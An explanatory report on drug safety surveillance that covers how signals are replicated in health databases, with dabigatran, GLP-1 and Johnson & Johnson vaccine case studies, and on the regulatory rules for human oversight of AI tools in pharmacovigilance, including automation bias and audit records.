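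The EU's counterpart is DARWIN EU, a network of health databases that EMA coordinates. By February 2026 it had 40 data partners covering more than 250 million patients in 18 European countries, according to EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*. One of its studies followed over 40,000 new users of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously reduce white blood cells. Such reductions were very rare and mostly happened in the first two months. PRAC used the result, with other evidence, to recommend less frequent blood tests.

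DARWIN EU studies take a median of 4.8 months from protocol approval to results. The previous year, EMA reported a median of 4 months. Local review boards alone need between 14 and 78 days to approve a protocol. A typical study would therefore miss PRAC's usual timetable of about four months for assessing a signal. EMA acknowledges that regulators want results within weeks. It also found that the available data could address 77% of the proposed research topics.

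CDC runs the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) with US health-care organisations. It can analyse new data every week for outcomes chosen in advance. For the Covid-19 vaccines, researchers compared people in the first three weeks after a dose with people three to six weeks after theirs. Both groups had chosen vaccination, which removes one large source of confounding. Testing every week raises the probability of a false alarm, so the statistical threshold has to be stricter than for a single test.

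A signal from the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) needs replication too. In January 2023, CDC and FDA disclosed that the system had flagged a possible stroke risk in people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. Medicare and Veterans Affairs records did not show the same pattern, and the agencies left their vaccination advice unchanged.

### Dabigatran and bleeding

Three cases show how these methods work, and none of them depended on an AI error. Dabigatran (Pradaxa) is a blood thinner that FDA approved in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. FDA soon received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding. Any blood thinner can cause bleeding, but *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) recounts that reports were arriving at a higher rate than for warfarin. In December 2011, FDA said it was comparing new users of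 the two drugs in Mini-Sentinel and advised doctors to keep prescribing dabigatran in the meantime.

FDA's program went to the data partners in August 2012. Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* gives these figures for people who had taken neither drug in the previous 183 days:

| October 2010 to December 2011 | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 12,195 | 119,940 |
| Days at risk | 1.18 million | 10.83 million |
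| Gastrointestinal bleeds | 19 | 338 |
| Bleeds per 100,000 days | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Bleeding in the brain was also about half as common with dabigatran. The FDA's November 2012 assessment of the Mini-Sentinel data found that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran (FDA, 2012). Ross Southworth and her colleagues, all FDA officials, later called the surge in reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting", according to Journal Watch (2013).

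The rate ratio in the table is 0.52, with a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.82, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Confounding is a better one, because the figures were unadjusted and the rate rose steeply with age. In a larger group of dabigatran users that included people who had previously taken warfarin, the rate was 0.9 per 100,000 days at ages 55 to 64 and 3.4 at ages 75 to 84. This run also didn't require a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so some of the warfarin users may have had quite different illnesses. Requiring a full year without either drug barely changed the rates (1.6 and 3.3), but the same confounding could affect both results.

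Randomised trials pointed the other way for gastrointestinal bleeding. Pooled, they put the risk 41% higher with dabigatran, as NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* notes. FDA (2014) then studied more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 and over, matching the groups and adjusting for many more differences between them:

| Outcome in Medicare patients | Hazard ratio, dabigatran against warfarin (95% interval) |
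|---|---|
| Major gastrointestinal bleeding | 1.28 (1.14 to 1.44) |
| Bleeding in the brain | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.46) |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
| Death | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |

For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, dabigatran users had about eight more major gastrointestinal bleeds and six fewer bleeds in the brain. FDA still considered the balance of benefits and risks favourable and did not change the label. It suggested that the earlier result differed because the patients in that analysis were younger, and noted that the earlier method had not allowed rigorous adjustment.

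FDA also wanted a more careful Sentinel study and posted the protocol at the end of 2013, as Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Bleeding Risk Gets Deeper FDA Scrutiny In Mini-Sentinel Project* reported. A Sentinel study of the same outcomes appeared nearly four years later, in November 2017. The researchers wrote that the first analyses had made only limited adjustment for confounders, according to Healio's *Dabigatran safe, effective alternative to warfarin for AF* (2017). The Hospitalist reports that bleeding outside the brain was similar overall with dabigatran and warfarin, but gastrointestinal bleeding was more common with dabigatran in patients aged 75 and over and in those with kidney problems.

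The surge of reports exaggerated the drug's overall danger, but the quick claims analysis used as the first replication missed a real increase in one kind of bleeding among older patients. Someone who stopped there would have got the main decision right but given the wrong advice to an 80-year-old with weak kidneys.

### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide and liraglutide, treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking them. Its preliminary review six months later found no link, but the agency could not rule out a small risk because the data were limited, according to Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026). In April 2024, PRAC similarly found that the evidence did not support a causal link.

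Individual trials had recorded too few cases to give a precise answer, so FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and again found no increased risk. Because trials assign the drug at random, confounding is much less of a problem than in claims data. But trials often exclude people with serious recent mental illness, who may be the patients doctors worry about most.

FDA also used Sentinel to compare about 1.16 million new users of GLP-1 drugs with 1.08 million new users of SGLT2 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drug. Both groups had type 2 diabetes and had just started a medicine, so they were more alike than GLP-1 users and the general public. After adjustment, FDA found no increased risk of intentional self-harm, overall or among patients who also had obesity.

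Each of the two studies makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Claims data can show self-harm that led to treatment, but they miss most suicidal thoughts, which trial participants could be asked about. The claims study covered ordinary patients, but all of them had diabetes, whereas many people now take these drugs only to lose weight. In early 2026, EMA was still examining how well DARWIN EU's databases record suicidality.

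In January 2026, FDA asked companies to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss products, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. The warning had been on the labels since approval (2014 for Saxenda) because of events seen with older weight-loss medicines, not because of the 2023 reports. FDA made the request two and a half years after it began investigating and more than two years after the Sentinel data ended in September 2023.

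### Clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, CDC and FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. They had received six reports of patients with both a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. All six were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill six to 13 days after vaccination. More than 6.8 million people in the United States had received the vaccine.

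The number of clots alone would have been weak evidence. If one person in 100,000 normally develops such a clot each year, about 2.6 cases would occur by chance among 6.8 million people in any two weeks. The six cases exceeded that, but the background rate is uncertain and could be higher. The cases were alarming because the patients also had low platelet counts, which rarely occur with this kind of clotting. European regulators had also just linked the same unusual illness to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology.

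The VSD covers less than 4% of the US population, so it could not have quickly confirmed or ruled out the signal. By 23 April, the agencies knew of 15 cases nationwide after about 8 million doses. If VSD members had received 4% of those doses, they would have had 0.6 cases on average, with a better than even chance of none. If the agencies had waited for the VSD to replicate the signal, they could have found no cases there and been wrongly reassured.

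There were also strong practical reasons to act. Doctors often treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous in these patients, so hospitals needed to know at once. Other Covid-19 vaccines were widely available, and Johnson & Johnson's made up less than 5% of the doses given in the country. The agencies lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal. In May 2022, FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another Covid-19 vaccine.

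The decision depended on details in individual reports. An AI summary that mentioned the clots but not the platelet counts would have left out the fact that made six cases enough to act on. Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues' rule for AI-generated signals allows this kind of action, because they treat replication as only one of several forms of supporting evidence.

### When replication can't give an answer

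Large databases still contain few users of a new drug, and rare harms need enormous groups. For two groups of equal size, the total number of cases a study needs is approximately:

cases needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln RR)²

RR is the relative risk the study should be able to detect. The formula assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a doubling of risk, a study needs about 65 cases across both groups:

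| Normal risk during the study | Users needed in each group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 22 million |

A study needs far fewer users to detect a tenfold increase in risk than a doubling. Suppose the blood-pressure tablet doubles a risk of one in 10,000, and the databases contain 20,000 users of each drug. The study would find about four cases against two. The ratio is 2, with an interval from about 0.4 to 11, which is compatible with anything from a protective effect to an elevenfold increase in risk. Reporting "no significant increase" would be accurate but nearly useless. For a drug this new, regulators may learn more from a few well-documented cases.

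AI can cause another kind of failure if it has coded several of the databases. Suppose four hospital groups use the same software to turn doctors' notes into diagnosis codes. The tablet's label advises liver tests, so doctors write "monitor for liver injury", and the software sometimes codes this as liver injury. In each database, 10 of the tablet's users have a real injury and 20 have a false code. The same number of people use the older drug, and 10 of them have a real injury and none has a false code.

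| | Tablet | Older drug | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One database | 30 | 10 | 3.0 (1.5 to 6.1) |
| All four combined | 120 | 40 | 3.0 (2.1 to 4.3) |

If the same software codes the records in four databases, a coding error can make all four agree on a false signal, and adding data makes the wrong answer look more precise. Negative controls such as ingrown toenails wouldn't help much, because the software codes them correctly. If the software also coded the side-effect reports, it could have produced both the original signal and its confirmation. It could also hide a real harm in every database at once, for example by filing jaundice under a skin term.

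Sentinel and DARWIN EU both depend on common formats, so a mistake in the shared rules for converting local codes could affect many partners, just as a fault in shared software could. DARWIN EU checks each partner's data when the partner joins and at each update, about every six months, and keeps a record of known problems. These checks are good at finding missing or impossible values, but they may miss a false code for liver injury because it looks like a correct one.

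The best protection is to find out how each database was coded and include at least one coded by a different process. The team should also compare a random sample of coded cases from each database with the original records or laboratory results. In the invented example, two-thirds of the tablet's coded cases would have no liver injury, so checking even 20 records would probably expose the fault. To find harms that the software missed, the team would have to look beyond the coded cases, for instance by searching the laboratory data for abnormal liver tests.

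### Acting before the answer arrives

A regulator that waits for replication may leave patients exposed to a real harm. One that acts at once may scare them away from a useful drug. Let H be the number of serious harms that acting now would prevent if the signal is real, after subtracting any harm the action itself causes. Let C be the number it would cause if the signal is false. If p is the probability that the signal is real, acting now does more good than waiting when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × C. This gives a threshold:

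act if p > C ÷ (C + H)

For the blood-pressure tablet, suppose replication will take five months and all the harms are equally serious. The figures might be:

| Provisional step | Harms prevented if the signal is real (H) | Harms caused if it is false (C) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter advising liver tests | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Advice not to start new patients | 30 | 10 | 25% |
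| Suspension | 40 | 60 | 60% |

The suspension causes so much harm because some patients would stop treatment without a replacement and have strokes. An assessor doesn't need a precise probability to use the table. If she thinks the signal has a 10% to 20% chance of being real, the letter is justified but the two stronger steps are not. Regulators can also send the letter now and decide on the other steps when the study is finished.

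The same reasoning helps explain why FDA handled its cases differently. Patients who stop a blood thinner risk a stroke, so a false alarm about dabigatran could have killed people, and FDA told doctors to keep prescribing it while the agency investigated. Pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine did much less harm because people could get a different vaccine, although the pause may have damaged confidence in vaccines generally. That harm is hard to put in a table, and leaving it out makes early action look less harmful than it is.

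A provisional step also needs a review date and a stated result that would end it. The vaccine pause had an expert meeting scheduled within days. Without a date, a precaution can easily become permanent, because nobody has to justify keeping it. A regulator that warns about the tablet today could commit to making a decision once the results of the claims study are available, and say in advance what it will do if the study is too small to be conclusive.

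## What rules require of the human reviewer

A company that sells a drug in the EU is legally responsible for monitoring its safety, whatever software it uses. The rules are much less settled on how closely its assessors must check that software. Most texts on the subject are non-binding guidance. The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions automation bias, but its rules on human oversight don't apply to most drug safety systems.

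### The CIOMS report

The most detailed guidance is the CIOMS report of December 2025, which is not binding. Regulators and company staff helped write it, but Durand (2025) noted in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, a presentation at an EMA forum, that their views aren't necessarily those of their employers.

CIOMS wants the level of human monitoring to match the harm that an undetected error could do. Every process needs some human oversight by default, and an organisation that omits it must justify the decision with a risk assessment and add other safeguards. CIOMS names automation bias as a risk, particularly with tools that did well in testing. Citing Rich and colleagues, it also concludes that highly accurate systems may need special monitoring because of the low prevalence effect.

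That warning is hard to reconcile with CIOMS's allowance for reducing human checks as confidence in a tool grows. Suppose reviewers found 40 errors in a tool's first 1,000 outputs and eight in the latest 1,000. The tool may now make a fifth as many errors, or it may still make 50 per 1,000 while reviewers catch 16% of them instead of 80%. Both explanations fit the record, but only the first justifies fewer checks. An organisation therefore needs to measure separately how well its reviewers detect errors, for example by planting some, before it reduces checks.

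The pressure to cut back on human review is partly financial. The CIOMS project web page *Working Group XIV* warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add.

### European medicines rules

Companies must meet the same requirements under EU pharmacovigilance law whether or not they use AI. They must train their staff, audit their work, keep records and appoint a qualified person responsible for drug safety. A company can hire a contractor to process reports, but it remains ultimately responsible.

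The practice modules on quality systems and signal management date from 2012 and 2017 and don't mention automation bias. They offer some indirect protection, because an assessor validating a signal is supposed to examine the individual cases, and an AI digest can't formally replace those cases. But the modules don't specify how to verify that the assessor read them.

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) makes companies responsible for ensuring that their models and data are fit for purpose. It uses "high patient risk" for systems that affect patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" for systems that substantially affect a regulator's decision. A program that dismisses signals could fall into both categories. The paper presents EMA's current thinking, but the company duties it describes rest on existing law.

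The paper is strictest about AI-written product information, such as a drug's list of side effects. It calls for close human supervision and a quality review that ensures the text is correct before a regulator sees it. Its stated reason is that language models produce plausible errors, but it doesn't discuss there why a reviewer might accept them.

For pharmacovigilance, EMA is more permissive and accepts that models may keep learning while in use. This could improve them, but if they learn from reviewers' decisions and a reviewer accepts a wrong classification out of habit, the model may learn it as correct and make the same mistake more often.

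EMA and FDA's joint *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) also covers evidence from drugs already on sale. One of its ten short principles is that oversight should be proportionate to risk. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are not formal guidance. Al-Faruque (2026) writes in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that drug sponsors "should consider" them.

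The principles don't mention automation bias, but one of them could do a lot to expose it. It calls for performance tests of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", so a company would have to test how assessors perform with the model as well as how accurate the model is. These tests would reveal little about automation bias unless some of the model's answers were wrong. The principles don't require tests to include wrong answers, and they don't set a pass mark.

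### FDA's risk matrix

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first defines the question that the model will help to answer. It then describes the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will consider alongside it. Next, it rates the model's risk on two scales:

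- Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer, compared with the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Risk rises with the model's influence on a decision and with the harm a wrong decision could cause. In one of the draft's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants need hospital monitoring after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, so both are high. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also tests a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence. The remaining steps are to plan tests that match the risk, run them, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

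Here is how the method might apply to two invented uses:

| | Duplicate removal | Drafted causality opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many patients do the tablet's 30 liver reports describe? | Did the tablet probably injure the 58-year-old man? |
| Context of use | Software merges reports, and an assessor can open each group | A model drafts an opinion, and an assessor edits and signs it |
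| Model influence | Medium, because she can compare the originals | Medium if she reads the narrative, high if she doesn't |
| Decision consequence | Usually low, but high when there are few reports | High if the opinion could help close a signal on a new drug |
| Model risk | Low to medium | High |

The ratings can differ between drugs. One wrong merge among 30 reports hardly matters, but if only three reports name a reaction, one wrong merge takes the count below the common screening threshold of three, and the signal disappears.

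The matrix is weakest on model influence, because a company rates it from its written procedure. Suppose two companies have the same procedure, under which an assessor reads the narrative before signing the AI's opinion. At one company, assessors open the narrative in 95% of cases, and at the other in 10%. Both would rate the model's influence as medium, although at the second company the model's opinion alone determines most outcomes. Automation bias raises a model's influence even when the procedure stays the same. A company should therefore measure influence, for example by comparing assessors' ratings with and without the AI's opinion, and measure it again after the tool has been in use for some months.

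CIOMS still cited the guidance as a draft in December 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared since. In July 2026, Bilodeau reported worries that changes in FDA's leadership would make it harder to get clear guidance on AI. Even a final version would normally contain recommendations rather than legal requirements.

The draft also excludes AI that only makes work more efficient and doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. Software that removes duplicate reports may not qualify for this exclusion, because it changes the number of cases behind a signal and so can affect patient safety. The draft is addressed to companies and other outside parties, and doesn't govern FDA's own tools, such as Elsa or the software that finds duplicates in its database.

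### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

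Read literally, that clause only requires the maker to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, without any evidence that they resist it. Lyell and colleagues warned their medical students about wrong alerts, but most of the students still followed them. A warning banner on an assessor's screen might therefore satisfy the clause with almost no effect on the assessor's decisions.

The article as a whole is more demanding, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". A maker would struggle to show this if its own tests found that users accepted most wrong outputs. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An assessor with three minutes per case could argue that she lacks support, though the Act doesn't set a minimum time.

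The Act has a stronger safeguard for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act requires nothing similar for drug signals.

Article 14 doesn't cover most drug safety systems, because it applies only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not pharmacovigilance. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concludes in *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026) that most AI uses in a medicine's life cycle fall outside the high-risk requirements. CIOMS is more cautious and recommends checking each system, with legal advice where needed. One likely exception is software that helps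 doctors manage individual patients, for instance by predicting who will react badly to a drug, because it may count as a medical device.

A program that ranks job applicants will generally have to meet Article 14, but one that ranks reports of patients who died after taking a company's drugs usually won't. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily as a design standard for drug safety tools.

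### Rules for a government's own AI

FDA's internal tools are subject to rules for all US federal agencies. The main one is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had a year to comply or stop using it, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

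The 2024 memorandum it replaced told agencies to combat automation bias by name. The newer one also requires training, but in more general terms.

Whether a drug safety tool is high-impact depends on how people use it. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. FDA could argue that an AI summary is only an aid because an assessor and a senior official make the decision, but the summary is the principal basis for that decision if the assessor closes a signal after reading nothing else. An agency that doesn't know how often its assessors open the original reports can't classify the tool reliably.

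Canada gives its federal departments less room for interpretation. Before they put an automated decision system into use, they must complete a scored questionnaire, which CIOMS describes as having 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. A signal-ranking tool might not count as an automated decision system, but a fixed questionnaire at least gives outsiders answers they can dispute.

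### Ben Green's objection

All these texts assume that a suitable person with the right information can oversee an AI system. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws.

Green argues on empirical grounds that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, because they struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, follow some bad advice and override some good advice. He therefore argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. The agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the people who chose or built the tool.

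This could happen in drug safety with the vaccine-report tool that HHS is developing. If critics object that the tool will generate false hypotheses about vaccine injuries, officials can reply that experts will review every one. That reply is reassuring only if someone has tested whether the experts reject well-argued false hypotheses from a language model.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

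His critics have some good replies. People are unreliable overseers but still useful, since the pharmacists in Lester and colleagues' trial resisted most of the bad advice. Without a supervised tool, the work often falls to an unaided reviewer with a backlog, who may miss more. A regulator can also test a signal in health records before acting on it, so human review isn't the only safeguard.

This last reply works for false alarms but not for missed harms, because nobody replicates a signal that a reviewer closed or never saw. The reviewer's check therefore matters most for missed harms, where it is also hardest to verify.

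Green's demand for evidence before adoption seems right, and meeting it would cost little compared with the tools themselves. An agency could run a trial with deliberately wrong outputs in a few weeks. His demand for public approval is harder to apply. It makes sense for a tool that could influence a political dispute about vaccines, but for software that merges duplicate reports and changes several times a year, it would delay useful improvements that few members of the public would have a view on.

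### Who answers for an error

Suppose an AI summary leaves out the 58-year-old man's dark urine, and an assessor at the company rates his case "probable". This and several similar mistakes then lead to an unjustified warning about the tablet. The vendor built the summariser, the company bought it, the assessor signed the rating, and the regulator relied on it.

The company has the clearest responsibility. CIOMS states that AI systems can't be accountable and that an organisation remains accountable for oversight even when a contractor carries it out. FDA took a similar position on manufacturing in April 2026, when it sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and control records, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026). When inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its manufacturing process, its representatives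 allegedly said they hadn't known about the requirement because the AI had not flagged it. The failure they described was an omission error, and a drug safety department that missed a signal for the same reason could expect a similar response.

The vendor answers mainly to the company, through their contract and the regular audits that CIOMS recommends. The company can use the contract to recover its costs from the vendor, but it can't pass on the duty it owes the regulator. Patients may struggle to hold a vendor liable, because they would have to connect one faulty summary to a warning and then to their own injury. EMA's reflection paper mentions a planned EU directive on AI liability that might have made such claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

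US law makes it hard to sue a federal agency over a judgement the law leaves to its discretion. If FDA misjudged a safety signal while using its own AI tool, pressure on the agency would therefore come mostly from Congress, auditors and the press. They can do little if FDA kept no record of what the software showed the assessor.

The assessor is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the rating. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as part of a car absorbs a crash. Blaming the assessor would be fair if she had enough time, knew the tool's weaknesses and still didn't open the report, but unfair if her manager expected 40 cases a day and nobody had told her that the tool drops early symptoms.

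CIOMS recommends naming an accountable person for each stage of a system's life, with a drug safety expert typically taking responsibility when the system goes into use. A governance group with members from different departments supervises the whole process and can suspend the tool. If the organisation also records who set the workload and who approved any reduction in checks, an investigator can trace an error to those decisions as well as to the assessor's signature.

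### Records that would show whether review was real

An FDA reviewer who closes a signal at triage explains why in two or three sentences. An outsider can't tell from this explanation whether the reviewer studied 30 reports or one AI summary. CIOMS recommends keeping the risk assessment, the test results, the oversight plan, the criteria for reducing checks, and details of each model version in use. EU companies should declare their AI in the master file that describes their safety system, and CIOMS expects inspectors to examine such documents more often. These records show what an organisation planned, but an inspector needs data from daily work to find out whether people reviewed the outputs.

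The override rate, or how often reviewers change the AI's output, is the obvious place to start, but it can mislead. In this invented example, two teams each review 1,000 AI drafts, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 40 | 2 |
| Good drafts overridden | 0 | 38 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 10 | 48 |

Team A and Team B both override 4% of drafts. Team A finds 80% of the errors, while Team B does no better than someone who changes drafts at random. The inspector can tell them apart only by checking a sample of overridden and accepted drafts against the original reports, or by looking at how many planted errors each team caught.

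Time per case is stronger evidence of poor review than of good review. At a normal reading speed, a 1,600-word narrative takes more than six minutes. If a log shows that an assessor typically signs such cases after 90 seconds, she can't be reading them in full. Spending twenty minutes on each is much weaker evidence that she reads them carefully, because she may have been answering email with the case open.

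For each case, an inspector would need the AI's output exactly as the assessor saw it, the model version, and a record of whether and when the assessor opened the source. The inspector would also need any rating the assessor recorded beforehand, the final rating, and the reason for any change. For the system as a whole, the inspector would need audit results for unflagged reports and an account of what the organisation did about each failure. Mondaq similarly advises companies to keep audit trails that show reviewers finding and resolving gaps in AI-generated content.

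Managers can spoil these measures by turning them into targets. Staff can meet a 5% minimum override rate by changing harmless details, and a minimum review time by leaving the window open. The detection rate for planted errors is harder to fake, provided staff don't know which cases contain them. Regulators could publish each team's detection and override rates without revealing anything about patients or individual assessors.

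The records also have to last long enough. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act generally requires users to keep automatic logs for only six months. An investigation such as FDA's into GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts can last much longer. EU rules require companies to keep pharmacovigilance data on a drug while it is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards, but it isn't clear that this covers a log of what the AI displayed. Unless a company treats the log as part of the case file, an investigator years later could find the man's report and the assessor's rating but not the summary that misled her.
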